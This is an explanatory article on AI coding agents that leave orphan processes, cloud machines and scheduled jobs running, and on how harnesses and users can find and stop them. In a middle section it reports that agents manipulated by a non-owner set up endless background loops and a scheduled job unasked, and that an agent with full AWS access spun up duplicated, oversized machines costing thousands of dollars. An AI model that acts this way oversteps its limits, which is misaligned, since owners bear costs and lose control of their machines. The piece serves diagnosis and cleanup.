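The processes multiplied while Claude Code was open and disappeared when the session ended. Removing the old `pgrep` appears to have fixed the problem, and other users had reported the same fix. Before finding the cause, the developer had used the shell's `ulimit` command to limit Claude Code to 1,000 processes, which left enough room to investigate the next time it happened.

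OpenAI's desktop software has also produced true zombies. In *Codex desktop app on macOS continuously creates zombie SkyComputerUseService processes*, a user matched the process IDs in the app's own log to zombies in the process table. The user then switched off a small preview window, restarted the app, and saw no new zombies. In *Bug Report*, on the ChatGPT app for macOS, another user notes that when a machine can no longer start processes, `kill` still works in a terminal that is already open, because it is built into the shell.

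### How far bug reports can be trusted

Like the two bug reports that Khan found, these reports don't establish how common the faults are, because nobody knows how many people reloaded Cursor without leaving orphans or how many Codex subagents cleaned up properly. A vendor's reply that several others have reported the same fault doesn't provide those numbers, and one fault can produce many posts.

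Whether users notice a leftover process also depends on its size. The Antigravity user noticed the database server because each copy took about 65 MB. The other servers took only 2 to 3 MB each, though the user thought they had been accumulating at the same rate all along. None of these bug reports concerns a cron line or a webhook, but those are even easier to miss, so their absence from the reports is no reason to think that agents rarely leave them behind.

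The causes suggested in these reports are less reliable than the process counts. A report on leftover Codex processes, reposted on longform.social, suggests failed clean-up of process groups, missing signals or uncollected exit statuses, but includes no test to tell them apart. Each would need a different fix, and uncollected exit statuses would produce zombies rather than orphans. *[BUG] Integrated terminal leaks Zombie CoreSimulator processes (assetsubscriptiond) during Flutter run cycles* describes thousands of "orphaned zombie" processes in Antigravity and more than 45 GB of memory use. Zombies alone could not use that much memory, so something else must have been running. The Antigravity report is the only one that mentions cancellation, but it lists cancelled tasks together with completed and restarted ones.

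An explanation is more convincing when someone has changed one thing and seen the leftover processes stop. This happened with the new Vitest command, the removal of `pgrep` and the hidden preview window. The explanation for Codex's subagent leak instead comes from reading the code.

### Four attempts to start an endless loop

In one case study from their two-week live trial of OpenClaw, Shapira and colleagues tested whether an outsider could get an agent to use up its owner's resources indefinitely. The idea came from an accident. Two agents appeared to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took one of them down. It turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then tried four times to produce a real loop.

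The outsider was a "non-owner", someone who could message the agents on the chat service Discord but had no authority over them. The agents, Ash and Flux, both used the Kimi K2.5 model.

The non-owner asked Ash to look for recently modified files and keep checking until nothing had changed. Ash found one file, checked at growing intervals for about three minutes, then declared the files stable and stopped.

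Ash was told to write the time of its latest check into a file and to watch whether that file stopped being updated. Each check would change the file, and the researchers hoped this would trap the agent in a loop. Ash instead wrote one shell script to update the file and another to monitor it, started both in the background and announced that the setup was complete. Neither script had a stopping condition.

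The non-owner then asked what would happen with ten such files. Ash listed wasted resources, scripts competing for the same files and logs, and processes that would be hard to manage or kill later. These problems applied to some degree to the two loops it had just started, but Ash failed to make that connection. Nobody had told it to stop the loops, and it left them running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

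Ash was to ask Flux about recent projects. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code for comparison. Ash recognized the confusion but did not step in. Flux realized its mistake after about six minutes and ended the conversation.

The non-owner told each agent to answer every post by the other with its thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Without being asked, the agents designed a protocol for coordinating with each other. Flux also created a scheduled job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

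The nine-day exchange averaged fewer than 7,000 tokens a day, a small amount for an agent. It followed from the instruction, since a reply that must end in a question always calls for another reply. The shell loops and the scheduled job are better evidence about processes and jobs left running, because the agents chose these methods themselves. Flux's job is an exception to the researchers' general observation that their agents rarely scheduled work without explicit instructions.

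A reboot would end the two shell loops unless something restarted them, so Shapira and colleagues go too far in calling all these results permanent changes to the owner's server. The scheduled job could survive a reboot, but it is less certain how much work it did, because scheduled tasks in the study frequently failed to run.

The wording of the requests may partly explain why the attempts ended differently. The file check had an explicit end point, which Ash reached within minutes, and two agents can finish comparing notes. Watching a file for staleness and answering every message have no end point, and these were the two requests that produced background loops and a scheduled job. Each request was tried only once, so this pattern is only plausible. Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that such failures can occur and explicitly did not estimate how often they do.

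None of the four attempts included an instruction to stop. The loops kept running after the request that created them had ended, on the machine of an owner who had not asked for them.

### The DN42 bill

Every forgotten cloud machine adds to a bill, whereas a forgotten process takes up capacity on a machine the user already has. In May 2026 an agent ran up a $6,531.30 charge in about a day while preparing to scan DN42, a network where hobbyists practise the routing techniques used on the internet's backbone.

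Lan Tian (2026) tells the story from the hobbyists' side in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. On 9 May the agent posted a request to join the network in order to index it. It said its user had set a deadline for the following week, when its key for Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), would expire. The members told it to read the registration guide.

According to InfoQ (2026), the operator had given the agent full access to an AWS account. The agent decided it needed five large machines, each with 48 virtual processors and a network connection of 22.5 gigabits per second, plus load balancers and cloud functions. Most computers on DN42 are small rented servers. The agent described its plan in a template for CloudFormation, an AWS service that creates a set of resources from one description. It applied the template repeatedly, and each time AWS created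 another set. Reapplying a template to an existing set normally updates that set, so the agent had presumably asked for a new one each time.

The size of the bill supports duplication as the main cause. Five machines running for 24 hours amount to 120 machine-hours, so if the machines in a single set had made up the whole $6,531 bill, each would have cost about $54 an hour. At an assumed price of $2 to $3 an hour, the machines in one set would cost $240 to $360 a day, and it would take roughly 18 to 27 sets running all day to reach the total. Charges for load balancers and network traffic would lower the number of sets needed, while sets created late in the day would raise it. The agent's choice of oversized machines made each set more expensive, but it can't explain the bill without duplication.

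Traffic may have added to the cost. Lan Tian's account includes a section on wasting the agent's outgoing traffic, which AWS charges for by volume, and another on attempts to trap the agent with endless content. At least some of the spending may therefore have been provoked.

The operator is the only source for the size of the bill. Kelly, who reviewed the episode for the software company Waxell, points out that the original messages are either behind a login or missing from the public archive, so the remaining sources are Lan Tian's account and what the operator told the network. About an hour after announcing that the agent was off, the operator emailed the bill to the DN42 mailing list and asked for donations in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so they had a reason to make the loss look large. But the operator later told members that AWS had cut the charge to $1,894, which someone trying to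 exaggerate would be unlikely to volunteer. Neither figure is evidence of the bankruptcy mentioned in Lan Tian's title.

The machines kept running while the operator wasn't paying attention, rather than after an order to stop. The operator noticed the spending only when the charge reached the card, and then shut the agent down. Shutting it down would have prevented further copies but would not by itself have deleted the machines already running, because AWS kept them running independently of the agent. The expiry of the agent's key would not have deleted them either. It would only have cut off the agent's access to the account, leaving it unable to remove what it had created.

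## How leftover processes are found

Linux doesn't keep a list of the processes an agent started, as a cloud provider does of its customers' machines because it bills for them. The Linux process table records each process's parent, process group and Unix session, but not whether an agent was involved or which agent session the process came from. A harness or a user can often work those out from what the table does record.

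### One script, four leftovers

Suppose a harness with PID 4000 runs a script for its agent on a Linux machine. It starts a shell in a new Unix session, connects it with pipes instead of a terminal, and puts it in a cgroup called `agent`. A cgroup, or control group, is a set of processes that the kernel tracks, and each new process starts in its parent's cgroup. The script starts a development server, a loop that checks the build (with `nohup`), a disk monitor (with `setsid`), and a test database in a Docker container.

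| Process | PID | Parent | Process group | Unix session | Cgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | 4100 | 4000 | 4100 | 4100 | `agent` |
| Development server | 4110 | 4100 | 4100 | 4100 | `agent` |
| `nohup` loop | 4120 | 4100 | 4100 | 4100 | `agent` |
| `setsid` monitor | 4130 | 4100 | 4130 | 4130 | `agent` |
| Database in the container | 5210 | 5200, a Docker helper | 5210 | 5210 | The container's own |

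The command `ps -eo pid,ppid,pgid,sid,cgroup,args` prints these columns for every process on the machine.

The harness then stops the task by signalling only the shell, as Claude Code apparently did in Li and colleagues' test of `TaskStop`. The shell exits, but the other four processes keep running.

### Parent links and subreapers

A search by parent, such as `pstree -p 4000`, starts at the harness and lists its children, their children, and so on. While the shell is running, this finds the shell, the server, the loop and the monitor, because `setsid` doesn't change a process's parent. Once the shell exits, the kernel gives the other three a new parent, and the same search no longer finds them.

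An orphan's new parent can be a process other than process 1. According to Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_CHILD_SUBREAPER(2const)* (2024), a process can register as a subreaper, which takes over init's role for its descendants. An orphan goes to its nearest living ancestor that has registered. systemd, the service manager on most Linux distributions, runs a separate copy of itself as a subreaper for each logged-in user. Orphans from a desktop terminal may therefore have a parent with an ordinary PID such as 1450. The test runs left behind under WSL, whose parent was an init with PID 2662, fit this pattern.

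A harness can also register as a subreaper. When the shell exits, the server, the loop and the monitor would then become direct children of the harness, process 4000, which would receive a signal as each one ended. The harness would also have to collect their exit statuses, or zombies would accumulate. Registering doesn't help after the harness crashes, because the orphans pass to the next subreaper up or to process 1 whenever the harness exits.

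### Names and ports

`pgrep -f` searches the command lines of all processes, whatever their parents. It can find all four leftovers, including the database, but only if the user knows a word from each command line. Without `-f`, it searches only process names, which Linux cuts to 15 characters. A script started as `bash watch.sh` has the process name `bash`, so `pgrep watch` would miss it.

The search can also return processes that aren't leftovers. If the user has started the same development server in another window, both servers have the same command line. The Codex user who killed supposed orphans and broke the running Codex had this sort of problem. An agent that runs `pgrep -f watch.sh` through `bash -c` may also match the shell running the search, because `watch.sh` appears in that shell's command line too.

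Servers are often quicker to find by port. `ss -ltnp` lists programs waiting for network connections, with their PIDs where the user has permission to see them. The loop and the monitor don't appear because they don't listen on a port.

### An environment marker

A harness can make its processes recognisable by setting an environment variable, say `AGENT_TASK=7f3a`, before it starts the shell. Environment variables are named values that a program normally passes on to everything it starts. On Linux, the file `/proc/4110/environ` contains the variables that process 4110 started with, so searching every process's `environ` file for `7f3a` finds the server, the loop and the monitor. This works even if a process has been re-parented or started with `setsid`.

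The search misses programs started with a fresh environment. `sudo`, which runs a command as another user, drops most environment variables by default. The search can also miss programs that overwrite their environment in memory to change the title that `ps` displays. Users can normally read the environment of only their own processes.

A marker shows what started a process, which may not be what uses it now. Some build tools start a background server on first use and keep it running for later builds. If an agent runs the first build of the day, the server carries the agent's marker even though the user's later builds depend on that server.

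### Process groups, `nohup` and `setsid`

The Linux manual page *credentials(7)* defines a process group as a set of processes with the same group ID. A child process inherits its parent's group. When a user types commands at a prompt, the shell creates a new group for each command or pipeline. A shell that runs a script normally leaves the processes it starts in its own group, which is why the server and the loop are both in group 4100.

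The library function `killpg` sends a signal to every member of a process group, and `kill -TERM -- -4100` does the same for group 4100 from a shell. This still works after the shell that started the group has exited, and Linux doesn't give the number 4100 to a new process while the group has members.

People often use `nohup` and `setsid` for the same purpose, but the two commands change different things. `nohup` starts a command with SIGHUP ignored. The Open Group's *nohup*, part of the POSIX standard for Unix systems, requires no other change that affects finding or stopping the process. The loop therefore stays in group 4100, and SIGTERM still ends it. The 4.3 BSD version also ignored SIGTERM, but the standard version doesn't.

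`setsid` takes a process out of its group. According to the Linux man page *setsid(2)*, the underlying system call creates a new Unix session and a new process group, with the caller as the only member of both. A signal sent to group 4100 therefore does not reach the monitor, even though the same script started it. Starting background services this way has long been ordinary practice, because the new session has no terminal and the services don't receive a terminal's Ctrl-C.

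In the example, the loop would survive with or without `nohup`. The kernel sends SIGHUP to a terminal's foreground process group when the leader of the Unix session exits, and this shell has no terminal. If the harness had given the shell a simulated terminal, the shell's exit would probably have ended the server but left the loop running.

### Unix sessions

A Unix session can contain several process groups, so searching by session can find more processes than searching by group. If the agent works in an interactive shell, each background command gets its own group but stays in the same session. `pgrep -s 4100` lists every process in session 4100. In the example, this finds nothing beyond the group search results and still misses the monitor.

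No single system call can signal every process in a Unix session, so a harness has to list the processes and signal them one by one or group by group. A process can start another while the harness does this. A harness that gives every command its own Unix session, as OpenDev does for foreground commands, must also keep every session ID.

### Cgroups

The cgroup search finds the monitor because a process stays in its cgroup when it is re-parented or calls `setsid`. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the kernel's reference document on the current version of cgroups, explains that every process belongs to exactly one cgroup and that a new process starts in the cgroup of the process that created it.

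Cgroups appear as directories, normally under `/sys/fs/cgroup`, and a program controls them by reading and writing files:

- **`cgroup.procs`** lists the PIDs in the cgroup. Writing a PID to it moves that process in.
- **`cgroup.events`** contains the "populated" flag, which is 1 if the cgroup or any cgroup below it has a live process, and otherwise 0.
- **`cgroup.freeze`** pauses every process in the cgroup and below it.
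- **`cgroup.kill`** sends SIGKILL to all of them.

In the example, `cgroup.procs` would contain 4110, 4120 and 4130. The file lists only processes directly in `agent`. If a test tool had put its workers in a cgroup below `agent`, the file could be empty while the workers were still running, but "populated" would still be 1. Heo illustrates this with a cgroup A that holds four processes. A has a child, B, with no processes of its own, and B has two children, C with one process and D with none. The flag is 1 for A, B and C. When the process in C exits, the flag changes to 0 for B and C and stays at 1 for A.

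The kernel can notify a harness when the `populated` flag changes, so the harness doesn't have to keep checking it. The harness can send SIGTERM to the listed processes, wait for the flag to become 0, and use `cgroup.kill` if that takes too long. Zombies don't count as live processes, so an uncollected exit status doesn't keep the flag at 1.

`cgroup.kill` is safer than a script that reads a cgroup's list of PIDs and kills each one. If a process started a child after the script read the list, that child would keep running. According to Heo, the kernel handles new processes that appear during the kill and also guards against processes moving between cgroups. However, `cgroup.kill` sends SIGKILL, which gives a database no chance to close its files.

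Freezing is useful when nobody is sure what the processes are for. The kernel sets a "frozen" flag once all the processes have paused, and the user can then inspect them before resuming or killing them. A frozen development server can't serve pages, so anyone using it will notice.

Cgroups work well only if the harness sets them up in advance, because moving a process doesn't move its existing children. If the harness put the shell into `agent` after the script had started the server, the server would stay outside. A harness running as an ordinary user also needs permission to write to certain files, including `cgroup.procs` in the closest common ancestor of the old and new cgroups. The same rule stops a process from moving itself out of the part of the tree that its user controls.

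If the detached processes that Claude Code cleans up on exit include those started with `setsid`, signalling the original process group wouldn't be enough to stop them all. macOS has no cgroups, so at least on that system Claude Code would need some other record of the processes, such as a marker or a list it builds while they are running.

### systemd services, log-out and lingering

systemd puts each service in a cgroup and uses the cgroup to stop it. This matters for agents that run as services, and for any service that an agent sets up. A setting called `KillMode` determines which processes get a signal. systemd's manual gives four values:

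| `KillMode` | Which processes get SIGTERM | Which get SIGKILL if they remain | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| `control-group` (default) | All in the cgroup | All in the cgroup, after a delay | Nothing in the cgroup |
| `mixed` | The main process | All in the cgroup, once the main process exits or the delay passes | Nothing in the cgroup |
| `process` | The main process | The main process, after a delay | Everything else |
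| `none` | None | None | Everything, unless the service's own stop command ends it |

The systemd manual advises against setting `KillMode=` to `process` or `none`, because processes can then keep running while systemd considers their service stopped. These processes stay in their cgroup, so `systemd-cgls`, which prints the cgroup tree, still shows them. If an administrator turns off the final SIGKILL, a process that ignores SIGTERM survives under any of the four `KillMode=` values.

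The `mixed` setting seems a good fit for a harness with its own clean-up code. Only the harness gets SIGTERM at first, so it can stop its commands in an orderly way, and systemd then kills whatever is left. Under the default, the commands get SIGTERM at the same time as the harness.

systemd can also end processes when a user logs out. GNU's *nohup* describes the command as a way to keep something running after log-out, but that depends on a systemd setting called `KillUserProcesses`. If it is on, systemd kills everything in the login's cgroup, including the `nohup` loop and the `setsid` monitor. Several distributions turn it off, and then both survive.

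Services that a user starts under their own copy of systemd normally end soon after the last log-out, but if lingering is on, that copy starts at boot and keeps running, along with its services, even when nobody is logged in. Running `loginctl show-user` with the user name shows whether lingering is on. If an agent turns it on to keep one service running, the setting affects all of that user's services and stays on after that service is removed.

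### Why the container is not in the agent's cgroup

The database is part of the agent's task, but the agent's shell never started it. The steps are:

1. The script runs `docker run -d`. This starts the Docker client, a small program that is a child of the shell. It is in the `agent` cgroup and carries the marker.
2. The client sends a request through a socket to the Docker daemon, a background service that was already running before the agent session began.
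3. The daemon has its helper, process 5200, start the database as process 5210 in a new cgroup.
4. The client prints the container's ID and exits.

A child inherits its cgroup, environment and process group from the process that creates it, and here that process belongs to Docker. The request in step 2 is not recorded in the process table. The marker is also missing from the container's environment, because Docker builds that environment from the request and the image and doesn't copy the client's variables.

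The container appears in `docker ps`, which lists running containers regardless of who started them. A harness that adds a label such as `agent-task=7f3a` to every container can filter the list by that label. Stopping the container through Docker is also safer than killing process 5210, because if the script had set a restart policy, the daemon would treat the kill as a crash and restart the container.

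Without `-d`, the client keeps running in the foreground, so the container looks like a child process of the shell, though it isn't one. The client passes SIGTERM on to the container by default, but it can't pass on SIGKILL, so killing the client with SIGKILL leaves the container running.

Other programs work the same way. tmux, which keeps terminal windows open in the background, starts every window from a server. If the user already had tmux running, a window the agent opens is normally a child of the user's tmux server and outside the agent's cgroup.

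### PID namespaces and disposable machines

A harness can avoid searching for leftover processes by running inside a container that it can delete. Containers use PID namespaces, which give a group of processes its own numbering and its own process 1. Every descendant stays in the namespace or in one nested inside it, and process 1 becomes the parent of any orphan unless a subreaper does. When process 1 ends, the kernel kills everything else in the namespace. Deleting the container would therefore end the server, the loop and the monitor without anyone listing them.

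The database might still keep running after the agent's container is deleted. Developers sometimes give a container access to the host's Docker daemon so that an agent can run tests that need containers. The daemon then creates the new container next to the agent's, so deleting the agent's container doesn't stop the new one.

Some harnesses run on the host, outside the container, and send only their commands into it, for instance through `docker exec`. Killing the `docker exec` client on the host can leave the command running inside the container until the container stops.

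A disposable virtual machine has its own kernel and can have its own Docker daemon. Deleting it ends all four leftovers, but also erases any results the user has not copied out and stops any development server the user still has open in a browser.

The table shows the result of each method for the example. Except where it says otherwise, the shell has already exited.

| Method | Server (4110) | `nohup` loop (4120) | `setsid` monitor (4130) | Container (5210) |
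|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent links, shell still running | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parent links | No | No | No | No |
| Parent links, harness is a subreaper | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Name | If known | If known | If known | If known |
| Environment marker | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Process group 4100 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Unix session 4100 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Cgroup `agent` | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
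| Container around the harness, Docker daemon outside | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Virtual machine around the harness and the Docker daemon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `docker ps` | No | No | No | Yes |

A Linux harness that combined a cgroup with labelled containers would find all four. If no cgroup or marker is in place, a user who comes to the machine later has to rely mostly on names, ports, start times and `docker ps`.

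### Reused PIDs

A PID identifies a process only while that process exists. Linux assigns PIDs in ascending order up to a maximum, then reuses free numbers. The maximum is 32,768 by default, though many distributions raise it to about four million. If a harness recorded PID 4110 for a server on Monday and that server has since crashed, a signal sent to 4110 on Thursday could kill an unrelated process, such as the user's text editor.

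Recording the start time as well makes a mix-up much less likely, because a new process with the same PID will have a different start time. The PID could still be reused between checking the start time and sending the signal. Linux prevents this with pidfds, handles that each refer to one particular process. The harness opens a pidfd for 4110, compares the start time, and then sends the signal through the pidfd. If the server has exited by then, the signal fails and no other process receives it.

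A harness doesn't need a pidfd for its own direct children. A child that has exited remains as a zombie until the harness collects its status, and until then the kernel can't give its PID to another process. A pidfd also covers only one process, so it would probably have made no difference in the `TaskStop` test.

### OpenDev's task list and stop procedure

OpenDev stops background commands by process group. Bui describes the procedure from start to finish:

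1. When a command goes to the background, OpenDev gives it a random seven-character ID and creates a record and an output file. It saves what the command printed during its first 20 seconds, and a separate thread adds later output.
2. The model can call `list_processes`, which returns the PID, status and running time of each recorded task. The status is running, completed, failed or killed. Another tool returns the last 100 lines of a task's output.
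3. To stop a task, the model calls `kill_process`. OpenDev sends SIGTERM to the task's whole process group.
4. It waits five seconds for an orderly shutdown.
5. If the process is still running, OpenDev sends SIGKILL.
6. It stops the output thread and closes its end of the simulated terminal.

If the script from the example ran as one background task, killing its process group would end the shell, the server and the loop. The loop ignores only SIGHUP, so SIGTERM is enough. The monitor and the container would keep running, even though `list_processes` would report the task as killed. Bui's explanation that killing the group terminates the command's child processes is therefore true only for children still in the group.

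The five-second wait could also leave a process running, depending on what OpenDev checks at the end. Bui refers to "the process", which may mean only the one OpenDev started. If so, the procedure would end when a shell exited promptly, and a server that ignored SIGTERM would never get SIGKILL. OpenDev could instead check whether the group still has live members.

The list includes only commands that OpenDev itself put in the background. If the model ends a foreground command with `&`, OpenDev doesn't record the resulting process as a background task. Each foreground command runs in its own Unix session, and therefore its own process group, so OpenDev could still find the process if it kept the group's ID after the shell exited, but Bui doesn't describe it doing this.

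OpenDev's design avoids the failure that Li and colleagues found in Claude Code. Like Claude Code, it records a wrapper process as the task, but it signals the wrapper's whole process group.

### macOS and Windows

macOS has process groups and Unix sessions, so `killpg` works as it does on Linux. It has no `/proc`, cgroups or pidfds. `ps -E` prints the environment that a process started with, though not for every program, so a harness can still use a marker. Orphans go to launchd, the macOS counterpart of systemd. When a job under launchd ends, launchd kills whatever remains in the job's process group unless its settings say otherwise. It would miss a `setsid` monitor that systemd's default would catch.

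On Windows, the closest equivalent of a cgroup is a job object. A harness creates a job and puts a process in it, and the process's children normally join too. The harness can then list the members, count the active ones or end them all. It can also have Windows end them when the last open handle to the job closes. Windows closes a program's handles when the program crashes, so this works even if no clean-up code runs. As with cgroups, processes that another service starts on request are outside the job.

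Windows doesn't re-parent orphans. Each one keeps the PID of its original parent, which is helpful until Windows gives that PID to another program. A search by parent can then attribute the orphan to an unrelated program.

On macOS and Windows, Docker usually runs Linux containers inside a virtual machine, so their processes don't appear in the host's process list. `docker ps` still lists the containers. The Windows process list also doesn't show the individual commands an agent runs in WSL, so the user has to run `ps` inside WSL to see them.

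### Tools that declare what they leave running

All of these methods reconstruct information that a tool could have reported when it started the process. *Child Process Leakage*, part of CLI Agent Spec's proposed rules for command-line tools that agents use, would require tools to report it. In its example, a command starts a file watcher and exits, so 100 calls by an agent leave 100 watchers running.

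Under the proposal, the tool's description would state that the command starts a background process, which command cleans it up, and how long the process may live, for example 3,600 seconds. When the command runs, its output would include the PID, the exact clean-up command and the path to a file that lists all the PIDs. A tool scores from 0 to 3, with 0 for orphaning its children and 3 for declaring them, tracking them in a file and offering one command that ends them all.

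Tools that return a cleanup command for whatever they start could cover cases that the process table can't. For example, a tool that starts a container could return a `docker stop` command with the container's ID, and the harness wouldn't need any code for handling cgroups. The tool's developer also knows how to shut the process down properly, whereas a harness that sends SIGTERM can't guarantee a clean shutdown. `docker run -d` already does part of this by printing the container's ID.

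The sample code has two faults, however. It requests a new Unix session twice for the same child, and the second request fails because the child already leads a process group. Its clean-up function also looks up the group through the child's PID. If the child has exited and its parent has collected the exit status, the lookup fails and the function treats everything as "already dead", even if other members of the group are still running. This is similar to the mistake in the `TaskStop` test.

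CLI Agent Spec also suggests that an agent kill the process group of any PID a tool reports. This is risky if the tool didn't create a new group, because its background process will have inherited the group of the program that ran the tool. That group could include the harness. An agent should check that the group's ID differs from the harness's group ID before it sends the signal.

The proposed test is too strict for some tools. It runs a command, lets it exit, and requires that no child processes remain. A command that correctly starts a file watcher would fail, because the watcher is supposed to keep running. A fairer test would run the declared clean-up command before checking for child processes.

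The approach depends on tool developers, and CLI Agent Spec acknowledges that an agent cannot reliably track the child processes of a tool that declares nothing. For such tools, it suggests looking for leftover lock files, but this finds only processes that use them. Declarations would also miss the three processes that the example script started on the user's machine, unless the script's author declared them. The agent wrote this script, and a harness could require it to list what it had started before ending its turn.

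## How leftover scheduled jobs are found

If each build check in the example takes two seconds, a single run of `ps` will miss it more than 99 times in 100. The scheduler's own list is the reliable place to look for the cron line, but most machines have more than one scheduler.

### Why killing the process doesn't remove the job

Cron is a background service that normally starts when the machine boots. According to Debian's *cron(8)*, it wakes every minute, goes through all the tables it has loaded and starts whatever is due. Each build check therefore descends from cron, and the methods that trace a process back to an agent don't work:

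- The check has a copy of cron as its ancestor, which `ps` displays in capitals as `CRON`.
- It runs outside the agent's process group, Unix session and cgroup.
- It lacks the agent's environment marker, because cron sets up a small environment of its own for each job.

Killing one check, or even everything in the agent's cgroup, therefore leaves the cron line in place.

systemd splits a scheduled job into a timer and the service that the timer starts. Stopping the service ends the current run, but the timer will start it again when it is next due.

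Deleting the cron line prevents further checks but doesn't end one that is already running. Restarting cron afterwards is unnecessary because it looks for changed tables every minute. The safest way to delete one line is `crontab -e`, which opens the table in an editor. `crontab -r` deletes the whole table, including any lines the user wrote.

### Where to look

| Scheduler | How to list its jobs | What the listing leaves out |
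|---|---|---|
| Cron, user tables | `crontab -l` | Other users' tables, including root's |
| Cron, system tables | Read `/etc/crontab`, the files in `/etc/cron.d`, and the scripts in `/etc/cron.hourly` and its daily, weekly and monthly counterparts | All user tables |
| `at`, for one-off jobs | `atq` | Other users' jobs, unless root runs it; the commands themselves |
| systemd, system timers | `systemctl list-timers --all` | Timers that belong to users |
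| systemd, user timers | `systemctl --user list-timers --all` | System timers and other users' timers |
| launchd, on macOS | `launchctl list`, plus the files in the `LaunchAgents` and `LaunchDaemons` folders | The schedule; system jobs, unless root runs it |
| GitHub Actions | Search `.github/workflows` for `schedule:` | Other repositories |
| Cloud schedulers | For example `aws scheduler list-schedules` or `gcloud scheduler jobs list` | Other accounts and regions |

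An agent that can use `sudo` may have written to root's table instead of the user's. `sudo crontab -u root -l` shows that table. Debian's *crontab(1)* recommends always giving `-u` after switching accounts with `su`, because `crontab` can otherwise pick the wrong table.

Some cron entries are easy to misread. A line that begins with `@reboot` runs once each time cron starts, so on a server it may do nothing for months. On Debian, cron ignores any file in `/etc/cron.d` with a dot in its name, such as `agent.check`, so the jobs in it never run.

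Cron's log can reveal a job that the user didn't find in any table. Debian's version logs the start of every job by default, and `journalctl -t CRON` prints those entries with the account and the command. The log also shows whether a suspicious line has ever run.

On machines that use systemd-cron, a replacement for cron, the same job appears in both the cron table and the list of systemd timers. According to DOKK's copy of the *crontab(1)* manual, the program automatically translates cron lines into timers. Its `crontab -s` command lists every user who has a table, which saves checking each account separately.

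`at` runs a command once at a set time. According to Debian's *at, batch, atq, atrm*, `atq` prints each pending job's number, time and user, and `atrm` deletes a job by its number. `at -c <number>` prints the job's commands. On Linux, `at` also saves most of the environment variables that were set when the job was created, so the printout may include the agent's marker. OpenBSD's *atq(1)* describes an option to sort jobs by creation time, which helps a user who knows when the agent was working.

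If a systemd timer is set to start automatically, `systemctl stop` stops it only until the next boot. `systemctl disable --now` stops the timer and cancels the automatic start. A timer that an agent created with `systemd-run` has no permanent file, so searching the configuration folders won't find it, but `systemctl list-timers` will. A launchd job that a user has unloaded can start again at the next login if its file is still in `LaunchAgents`.

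A scheduled workflow is a file in a code repository that makes the hosting service run commands on its own machines at set times. GitHub runs these schedules only from the default branch, so a workflow an agent left on another branch won't run on schedule until somebody merges it. GitHub also turns off scheduled workflows in public repositories after 60 days without activity. GitLab keeps schedules in the project's settings, so they can't be found by searching the repository's files.

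### Finding out who wrote a cron line

In the example, `crontab -l` might print:

`*/5 * * * * /home/user/check-build.sh`

Debian's *crontab(5)* defines the format as five time fields followed by a command, with no field for an author or creation date. System crontabs add a username, but it identifies the account the job runs under. An agent normally works under the user's own account, so its entries and the user's end up in the same file, and the file's modification time shows only when the file last changed.

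A harness could keep the missing information in a comment, in snapshots of the table taken before and after the task, or in a log of the agent's commands.

| Remedy | What it shows | What it misses | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker comment | Which task a line belongs to, for as long as the line exists | Lines written without the marker | Someone copies a marked line for another purpose |
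| Snapshots before and after | Every line added, changed or deleted in between | Changes after the second snapshot; schedulers nobody included | The user, or another agent, edits the table during the task |
| Log of commands | The command that wrote the line, and the request behind it | Lines written by a script, if the log records only the script's name | A logged command may have failed |

Cron passes a comment at the end of a job's line to the shell as part of the command. The shell ignores it, so a marker such as `# agent-task=7f3a` is harmless there. Putting `AGENT_TASK=7f3a` in front of the command works better, because the shell sets the variable for the script. The marker then appears both in the crontab and in the script's environment whenever it runs.

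Snapshots are the best starting point because they don't depend on the agent following a convention. They can also reveal jobs the agent deleted by mistake. `crontab -` replaces the whole table with its input, so an agent that pipes in only one new line deletes all the existing ones. The user can restore them from the first snapshot.

A log is most useful for explaining a cron line that a snapshot has found. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a system for long-running agents that records every tool call in append-only files and links each call to the cycle, or round of work, that led to it. Even this record wouldn't show what a setup script did to the cron table unless the script printed it. A cron line also stays until somebody deletes it, so it can outlast the log. Claude Code's routine clean-up, for instance, eventually removes old conversations.

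### Claude Code's own scheduler

None of the commands above list the tasks in Claude Code's built-in scheduler. Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* describes three tools that the model uses to manage them:

- `CronCreate` schedules a task. It takes a five-field cron expression, the prompt to run, and whether the task repeats.
- `CronList` lists the tasks with their IDs, schedules and prompts.
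- `CronDelete` cancels a task by its ID.

A user can list an agent's scheduled tasks by asking it "what scheduled tasks do I have?" Each session has its own tasks, up to 50, so a user with several sessions open needs to ask in each one. A task runs a prompt rather than a fixed command, so the model decides what to do on each run and could start another server or write another cron line.

Users can also create tasks with the `/loop` command. `/loop 5m check the deploy` runs the prompt "check the deploy" every five minutes. Without the `5m`, the model picks a delay of between one minute and one hour after each run. Soldani (2026) warns in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* that typing `/loop` alone starts a new loop, which continues unfinished work and looks after the current branch's pull request. Someone checking for leftover loops could easily start one by mistake, because the command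 looks like a way to list them.

The keys for stopping an agent stop only some of these tasks. Soldani checked the behaviour below against Anthropic's documentation in November 2026.

| Task | Esc | Ctrl+C | Restored when the user resumes the agent session? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-paced loop, waiting in an ordinary session | Stops it | Stops it | No |
| Self-paced loop, waiting in a background session that the user has opened | Stops it | Pressed twice, leaves the session; the loop continues | No |
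| Fixed-interval loop | No effect | No effect | Yes, unless it has expired |
| Task the user asked for in ordinary words | No effect | No effect | Yes, unless it has expired or its only run time has passed |

A user running both kinds of loop could press Esc, see a notice that the pending run has been cancelled, and not realise that the five-minute loop is still active. To stop it, the user has to ask the agent to cancel it, end the session, or wait seven days for it to expire.

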